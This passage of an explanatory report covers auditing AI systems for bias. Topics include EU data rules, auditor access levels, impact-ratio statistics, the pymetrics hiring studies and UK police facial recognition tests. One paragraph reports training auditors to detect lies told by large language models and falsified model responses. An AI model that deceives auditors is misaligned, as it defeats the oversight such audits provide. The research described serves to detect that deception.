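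The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers the deployers of high-risk systems, along with the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet all of these conditions:

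- No other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people with duties of confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
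- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These safeguards protect people from misuse of very personal information, but they may also hinder audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep the data from an independent auditor, even one the company has hired. A company might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but the article leaves this unclear. Deleting the data may also prevent a regulator from repeating the calculation. The company could still publish the totals for each group, though outsiders would have to trust that it had counted correctly.

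The article states that it does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must look for it, but for hiring and credit products this duty will apply only from 2 December 2027, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Until then, a vendor in Europe may collect the data for a good bias test and decide not to run one. New York requires the test but does not make employers collect the data.

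### Black-box access or more

A Local Law 144 audit can be done from a spreadsheet of applicants and results, without the auditor ever running the tool. The law does not say what access the auditor should have, and most of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues read did not mention it. Auditors can have several levels of access:

| Access | What it permits | What it still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Ratios for past applicants | How the tool would treat anyone else |
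| Black-box | Trying inputs of the auditor's choice | Why the tool gives its answers, and what its developers intended |
| Gray-box | Seeing some extra detail, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Most of the model's internal workings |
| White-box | Examining the model's internal calculations | How employers use the results |

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum partly because it gives clear evidence. If the auditor submits an application and the tool rejects it, nobody can attribute the rejection to a recruiter. The auditor can test a product before release and repeat the test after the vendor replaces the model. Black-box access also doesn't require the vendor to reveal its code.

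Cen and Alur suggest deciding whether an auditor needs more access by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that the tool treats two groups alike, and decides how much risk of a false accusation is acceptable. The auditor can then work out what evidence would overturn the presumption and ask for the access needed to get it. Tying each request to a purpose should make it harder for a vendor to dismiss it as a speculative search for wrongdoing.

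Companies can also give auditors more access without handing over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. One proposal, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend considering, would do this by letting auditors run any test they like through a remote connection.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access the auditor had to the model, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was, as a proxy for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's yes-or-no prediction. Higher levels added the raw score behind the prediction, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between input and output.

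In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with a deliberately wide range of gaps, each trained on 5,000 synthetic records. They trained the auditing network on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. The network could make between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate, split evenly between the two groups.

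Data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger auditing network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller networks. Greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. If a model outputs yes for about half of each group, an auditor who simply compares 50 answers from each group will have a standard error of about 0.10. With 5,000 answers per group, it would be about 0.01.

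The result was the opposite when the auditor had to detect falsified responses. The company secretly replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input that had the opposite prediction. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When it saw only the predictions, the auditor stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. Internal access helps because the model's calculations keep some trace of the input, which a yes or no answer does not.

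These numbers cannot be assumed to hold for hiring software. The classifiers had only five inputs, one of which was the person's group, while a résumé screener reads free text that may indicate race only indirectly. The researchers also knew the true gap in every model they used to train the auditor. A real auditor typically has one product and does not know its true gap. Goyal and colleagues warn that their results do not represent all audit tasks, and a third experiment supports this. They trained auditors to detect lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds.

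In the experiments, the data came from queries, and the researchers could invent as many as they liked. New York's auditors have too few records of real applicants whose race and sex are known. Extra queries can't replace those records, because queries show how the model behaves but not what happened to the people who applied.

If an audit law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, complete records and many queries help them more than access to the model's internals. Deeper access is worth demanding when the auditor has reason to doubt that the company's answers are genuine.

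## Measuring disparities in selection rates

An auditor with good records can calculate an impact ratio in minutes. Deciding which applicants to group together and how much data the ratio needs to be reliable is harder. The same tool can pass or fail on the same records, depending on those decisions.

### Size and chance

The impact ratio is *s*₂ / *s*₁, where *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group and *s*₂ is the rate of the group the auditor is checking. It measures the size of a gap but does not account for how many people applied. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, whether each group has 50 people or 500. With 50 in each group, the tool recommended 20 white and 15 Black applicants, a difference of five people that could easily be due to chance, but with 500 in each, the difference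 is 50 people, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Auditors usually check for luck with a two-sample z-test. The auditor assumes that the tool recommends both groups at the same underlying rate, estimates that rate (*p*) from everyone together, and works out how surprising the observed gap would then be. If the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants:

*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

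*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The denominator of the second fraction is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance would produce a gap at least that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

In the example, *p* is 0.35. With 50 people per group, the standard error is √[0.35 × 0.65 × (1/50 + 1/50)] = 0.095, so *z* is 0.10 / 0.095, or about 1.05. With 500 per group, the standard error falls to 0.030 and *z* rises to about 3.3.

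Statistical significance is a poor test by itself because even a trivial gap is significant in a very large sample. If a tool recommends 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 100,000 people in each, the impact ratio is 0.98 but *z* is about 4.5. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) therefore follows EEOC guidance and counts a disparity as adverse impact only if both the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

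New York City requires the ratio but not a significance test. An employer with 50 applicants per group would have to publish the ratio of 0.75, but would not have to disclose that the difference might be due to chance. The published summary must also give each group's selection rate and number of applicants, so a reader who knows the formula can run the test.

### Small groups and many comparisons

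The rules of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection include a worked example that shows how unstable these ratios can be. An employer uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor divides them into 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Four of the applicants are Pacific Islander women. Two of them score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. If one more had, the ratio would have been 1.00.

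Ten of the 14 ratios in this example are below 0.8. In z-tests comparing each of those ten groups with Hispanic men, who have the joint highest rate, *z* reaches 1.96 only for white men, white women and Asian women. Part of the problem is that the rules compare every group with the highest of the 14 rates. When groups are small, the highest rate is partly luck, and a rate raised by luck lowers the other groups' ratios.

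Even the three significant results are doubtful, because the auditor has made so many comparisons. If an auditor tests 100 gaps that are all due to chance, about five should reach 1.96. A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The auditor converts each *z* into a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* tests, the limit for the smallest is 0.05/*m*, for the next 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should then be false alarms.

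The culture-fit example has 13 comparisons, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/13, or about 0.004, to be statistically significant. The smallest p-value, for Asian women, is about 0.009, so none of the three results remains significant. With 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, the auditor has too little data to tell whether the tool is fair.

New York's exclusion of groups that make up less than 2% of the data is a strange way to deal with unreliable ratios, because reliability depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. The four Pacific Islander women make up 2.4% of the culture-fit data, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio. But pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which summarizes a 2025 audit of a hiring product based on computer games, gives no ratio for 2,440 applicants of two or more races, who made up only 1.6% of the applicants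 whose race was known.

The rules require auditors to publish the selection rates of excluded groups, so readers can easily calculate the missing ratio as 0.527 / 0.590 = 0.89, with a *z* of about 5.9. The gap is modest, but the auditor had plenty of data to measure it.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, used census figures to identify which groups the exclusion is likely to affect in New York City. Native American and Pacific Islander residents each make up far less than 2% of the population. People of two or more races make up about 3.4%, but the men and the women each fall below 2% when counted separately. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas, want the city to drop the exclusion. Dropping it would restore the missing ratios, including some based on only a few people,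 so the change would work best if auditors also had to publish a significance test or a margin of error.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Pooling the records of several jobs gives bigger groups but can hide a disparity in one of the jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study by Bommasani and colleagues, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

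| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.91 |

The finance result fails the four-fifths rule, and with a *z* of 6.3, it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled result passes comfortably, but favorable results for warehouse applicants do not help Black applicants for finance jobs.

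Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first job and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47, even though the tool treats the groups identically within each job. A pooled ratio is therefore unreliable evidence of whether a tool is biased.

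The 1978 federal guidelines, which the EEOC has voted to rescind, called for employers to examine adverse impact job by job, but New York's rules do not. In one of the department's examples, a vendor provides applicant records from multiple employers, and the auditor calculates a single set of ratios from them.

### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

The vendor pymetrics provides the best evidence of how much pooling can hide, because researchers have examined its product at several stages. Applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as attention, willingness to take risks and altruism. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games. A model learns to distinguish their play from other people's and recommends applicants who play like the staff.

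This method could easily reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. To prevent that, pymetrics tested each model before release on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. The company said it would rebuild or abandon the model if the impact ratio for any sex or racial group was below 0.8.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of this process. The auditors were computer scientists at Northeastern University, and pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university. In the summer of 2020 they read the company's source code and the working files for seven client models, and they had the full data for one of them.

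The auditors of pymetrics confirmed that the code calculated the selection-rate ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. They also fed in manipulated staff data, as a dishonest client might, but no biased model passed the test. The software would not have stopped a pymetrics employee from skipping the test, but a second employee had to review each model against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

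The auditors also looked at how pymetrics filled in missing game results, which were more common in some groups than others. The company replaced each missing value with the median for all players, which might have misrepresented groups that played differently. When the auditors tried other methods, the impact ratios barely changed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was narrow. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard and not to examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use or assess whether the games predict job performance. They examined the test that pymetrics ran on past players before releasing a model, not the results for people who later applied for the jobs. They warned that the two groups might differ, but were partly reassured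 by the company's statement that it replaced models that failed on real applicants.

Researchers at pymetrics later published results for real applicants. Across 60 jobs and about 400,000 candidates, the average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. These averages are reassuring, but even with an average of 0.93, individual jobs could have ratios well below 0.8.

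### One position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained a much larger set of records from pymetrics, covering December 2018 to December 2022. It contained about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company review the paper for confidential information but not veto its findings.

The pooled figures again looked acceptable. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately. According to Fortune (2026), they did not dispute the company's arithmetic but argued that the company had asked the wrong question.

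| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

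The last column uses the corrected results, which differ greatly from the uncorrected ones. It isn't obvious which figure a regulator should use. Correcting makes sense for a claim about the vendor as a whole, because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the EEOC may choose to investigate a single employer. A lawsuit by an applicant rejected for one job would involve one comparison rather than 772.

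The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough data on Black applicants. The researchers required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. The other 974 positions could not be tested, so it is unknown whether they had adverse impact against Black applicants.

About a tenth of the tested positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, so the affected positions tended to be large. The method may partly explain this, because a position with more applicants has a higher *z* for the same gap, which makes a disparity easier to detect. Some smaller positions may have equally low ratios that the test could not distinguish from chance.

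To estimate the harm, the researchers calculated how many more applications the tool would have recommended for the affected positions if it had selected every group at the same rate as the most selected group. It would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

Grouping similar jobs together could still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures came from no more than ten positions each.

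Comparisons by sex alone revealed little adverse impact. After correction, 17 positions showed it against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8% of applications from Black women and 35.4% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Both shares are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants overall. One reason may be that each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and that rate is usually higher when there are more groups.

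It is unclear from the records why so many positions failed if pymetrics tested every model before release. One possibility, which the 2021 auditors had raised, is that applicants for a particular job differed from the past players in the bias group. The company's yearly checks were supposed to catch such cases, but the study does not show how quickly they did.

### How far the findings reach

About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because some affected applicants were missing from the analysis and some positions had too little data to test. This expectation is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, but the missing data could have raised or lowered the ratios, as in the New York audits.

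The researchers also applied a US legal standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London, so US discrimination law may not cover some of the 82 positions. Even for a US position, adverse impact is a reason to investigate, not proof that the employer broke the law.

The researchers also did not know how employers used the recommendations. They treated "not recommended" as a rejection because a position received about 2,400 applications on average and nobody could have read them all. This assumption is plausible for large employers, but some clients received the results in three or five bands instead of two.

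All the records are several years old and came from one vendor, pymetrics, whose games are unlike the résumé screeners that many employers use. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, and Harver now sells the product. In 2025, pymetrics summarized a BABL AI audit that covers applicants from 2024. In that audit, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any race, at 59.0%, and no reported ratio was below 0.91.

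The product may well have improved, but the New York audit can't confirm it because it reports one table for all employers and positions, the method that had concealed the earlier disparities. Race was unknown for 317,513 people, about two-thirds of the total. The vendor's guide for customers labels ratios above 0.9 "No Evidence of Bias", which includes the ratio of 0.91 for Asian applicants. The gap between Asian and Black applicants is small, but with a *z* of about 12 it is certainly not due to chance. BABL AI was more careful, stating that it had not certified the model as "bias-free".

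Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact for each position. This would not work for an employer that hires three people a year, and a vendor with thousands of positions would produce an unreadable report. As a compromise, auditors could keep the pooled table and add how many positions they tested, how many failed and how many had too little data. Each employer could also receive the results for its own positions.

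### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant may face the same judgment repeatedly. If the vendor's tool recommends an applicant for none of the positions they applied to, Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection.

Some people will be rejected everywhere they apply even if employers decide independently. If four positions each reject 41.8% of applicants, the average in the pymetrics data, and the decisions are unrelated, about 3% of people (0.418⁴) will be rejected from all four. Among real applicants to four positions, 10% were. The study used a more exact baseline, based on the rejection rates of the positions people had actually applied to. The observed rate of rejection from every position was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications examined.

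There are two likely mechanisms. Employers sometimes shared a model, so an applicant received the same score at each of them; 42 models served more than one employer. More often, the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect an applicant's later applications throughout that period.

For comparison, the researchers analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralized screening.

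The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weak applicants would tend to fail repeatedly even if every employer used a different and excellent test. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They also had few extreme cases to study, as only about 20 people (4% of a group of 522) failed at all ten of their positions.

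A simulation gives a better idea of whether rejected applicants had any chance. The researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, but finding the right employer could take many attempts. People applying to a random selection of plausible positions would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

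Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. If three people compete for two jobs, one is left without a job whether the employers use the same ranking or different ones, because the number of jobs is fixed. They also argue that getting past a screening tool is of little value to someone who doesn't get the job.

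This is a good reply to the claim that shared screening raises unemployment, but a weaker one to the complaint that the wrong people miss out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that different people would probably lose under the two systems, and if the games have a fault, a shared system will repeat it at every employer that uses them. They also see an advantage in this, because a fault in a single algorithm may be easier to find and fix than many faults across many algorithms.

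That advantage depends on somebody looking at the vendor's records as a whole, and a Local Law 144 audit doesn't link one person's applications across employers. A person rejected by ten employers appears as ten separate rejections, which an impact ratio can't distinguish from the rejections of ten different people. People rejected everywhere also may not share a race or sex, in which case discrimination law may give them no remedy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, where repeated rejections of the same person are visible.

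### Scores above the median

For tools that score applicants, New York's scoring rate is the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. An auditor can therefore calculate it without knowing the cut-off, and can compare tools that use different scales. Because about half of all applicants score above the median, the ratio between groups' rates is based on more people than it would be with a cut-off near the top of the list, and is less affected by chance.

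But few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the published impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and their ratio is 0.25. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 2.8), but the required figures don't show it.

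This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out. If the men in the example have more very high scores and more very low ones, the two groups can have the same median even though most of the top scorers are men.

The median can mislead even when the groups' scores have the same spread. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small difference. About 54% of men and 46% of women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the tool selected only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio would be about 0.70. The tool would pass the four-fifths rule at the median but fail it at a cut-off that a popular employer might well use.

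The 2021 audit of pymetrics showed that whether a model meets the four-fifths rule can depend on the cut-off. The company tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles, the usual boundaries of its "recommended" and "highly recommended" bands. The auditors, Wilson and colleagues, tried a range of cut-offs on one model and found that it met the rule up to the 80th percentile, so an employer that interviewed only the top 5% could not have relied on that result.

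BABL AI audited the same product using only the 50th percentile, although it noted that clients can change the bands. New York could require a ratio at the cut-off each employer uses. Some employers have no fixed cut-off and work down a ranked list until they have enough candidates. For them, an auditor could report the ratio at several points, such as the top 5%, 10% and 25%, along with the number of people in each group, so readers could judge how much of the gap might be due to chance.

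## Testing for unequal errors, job relevance and fairer alternatives

An impact ratio shows how many people a tool selects from each group, but not whether it selects the right ones. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The tool selects 40 men and 40 women, so the impact ratio is 1.00. Its decisions might nevertheless look like this:

| | Men | Women |
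|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 36 | 24 |
| Qualified but rejected | 14 | 26 |
| Unqualified but selected | 4 | 16 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 46 | 34 |

A qualified man has a 72% chance of getting through (36 of 50) and a qualified woman 48% (24 of 50), but a Local Law 144 audit would show no disparity.

Auditors describe these mistakes with two rates. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects, here 28% for men and 52% for women. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects, here 8% for men and 32% for women. The tool makes both kinds of error more often for women, but the errors cancel out in the selection rate.

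Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why New York City chose the impact ratio, since an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants were qualified. Employers seldom know this because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. But the two auditors call the ratio misleading as a way to decide whether a system is fair.

Equal selection rates can also hide different treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favors a group because of one feature and penalizes it because of another, so the effects cancel out. To detect this, an auditor can estimate how much each feature contributed to each decision, then train a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the decisions rest on different reasons for different groups.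 Some of those reasons may be legitimate, such as a difference in people's training, so Ferrara also proposes a test for any link between group and ranking that remains after accounting for relevant qualifications.

### Why the measures conflict

A useful tool can't have both equal error rates and equal selection rates across groups if the share of qualified people differs between them. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, but only 30 of 100 in group B. If the tool selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group, its error rates are identical, but it selects 56 applicants from group A and 38 from group B.

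| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified people selected | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.56 = 0.68, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Precision, shown in the last row, is also lower for group B, so a recommendation is less reliable for someone from that group.

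To see why, let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people selected and *f* the false positive rate:

selection rate = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*

precision = *qt* / [*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *q* differs, the selection rates can match only if *t* = *f*, which means the tool is no better than a lottery. Precision can match only if *f* is zero, which means the tool never selects an unqualified person. Forcing the selection rates to match makes the errors unequal. To select 56 people from group B, the tool would have to include at least 26 of the group's 70 unqualified people, a false positive rate of at least 37%.

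The dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, arose from this conflict. ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The vendor replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both statements could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups.

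An auditor has to decide which error matters most, since false negatives harm qualified applicants and false positives harm people whom software wrongly links to a crime. The auditor also has to check the true rates, because a biased record of who is qualified or who reoffended will distort every measure based on it.

### Face recognition and the match threshold

Error rates are much easier to measure in face recognition because testers know who is in each photograph. Gender Shades used this knowledge to test software that labels a face as male or female. More recent tests examine software that identifies people by giving each pair of photographs a similarity score and reporting a match if the score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software reports fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

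In *FRTE Demographics*, the US standards institute NIST measures false matches in face recognition by comparing good-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST attributes most false matches to similar facial anatomy, so better photographs won't eliminate them. It uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so its figures are an imperfect guide to false matches among minorities within one country.

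False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Verihubs, a vendor, quotes a NIST example in which the same threshold gave one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a rate some 700 times higher. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a smaller gap, with false match rates of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and 0.025% for Black men. The association stresses that all these rates are low.

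A false match rate of 0.1% may be tolerable when a phone compares a face with one stored photograph of its owner. But if police compared a Black woman's face with photographs of 30,000 other Black women at the same threshold, they could expect about 30 false matches.

### The UK police database

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has published unusually detailed figures for facial recognition software that police use. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of version 5.5 of a product from the vendor Cognitec. Police forces use this software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, for faces resembling an unknown person's.

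The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 others it did not, so anyone the software returned above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the results in percent of searches:

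| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At 0.80, searches for Black women gave false positives 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, no group had false positives, but the software missed more people. It found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

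Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% estimate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for white women.

A false positive puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, because they may become a suspect. This person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for, so the mix of searches also affects who appears in the results. The laboratory estimated the makeup of false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70 if the searches matched the makeup of people arrested. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests in its figures but would make up 9% of the false top candidates. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests but would make up 29% of those candidates.

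### What the authorities did with the results

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches but reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

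That drop doesn't show how many useful leads police lost, because it combines true matches with false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. The loss may be greater in practice, because police often have only security camera footage, while the volunteers' photographs were generally good.

The *Summary* (2025), published that December by the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances" and that police settings found the true match in over 99% of searches. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold. But in the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large.

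The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents elected overseers of the police, concluded that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

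Cognitec replied that the police had an old version. It told Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). A presentation by Grother of NIST shows large improvements in one vendor's software between 2017 and 2026, and also lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. An audit of a vendor's latest version may therefore not apply to the version a customer runs.

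The Home Office bought a replacement from another vendor, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same test photographs, the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. At a higher threshold of 7727, it found the correct person in 97.4% of searches for Asian volunteers but 92.5% for Black volunteers. At a lower threshold of 2010, false positives varied significantly with age, though not with race or sex.

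In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the replacement as "without bias" and said that forces could start using it the following year. This is true for good photographs within the range of thresholds tested. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, police can later change the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Police made that kind of decision in 2024, when they restored the lower threshold.

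Software that scans crowds for people on a watchlist shows the same pattern. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory judged one such product equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. At 55, only three volunteers caused false alerts: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory accepts any difference that is not statistically significant, and with three cases only the most extreme disparity could be detected.

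Records of real-world use have the same limitation. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 10 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police system in 2024–25 were false. That is a good record overall, but ten errors are too few to show whether the risk differs between groups.

Essex Police paused its live scanning after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

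### What human reviewers change

The Home Office's main response to the bias was that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews any match, and both should look for other evidence before anyone acts. The laboratory tested only the software, not these checks, so its figures don't show how often a false match leads to police action.

The checks may not remove the bias. The software returns the most similar faces among millions, so its false matches are likely to be hard for a person to reject. In November 2026, a police inspectorate report requested by the Home Office found that some investigators did not know the results were only intelligence and needed corroboration. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on the results too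 heavily and took inappropriate action. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) makes a similar point about US fraud investigators, who tend to rely too much on an AI risk score or look for familiar kinds of fraud. Ugale considers these habits predictable and recommends that audits examine both the accuracy of a tool's model and how people use the tool.

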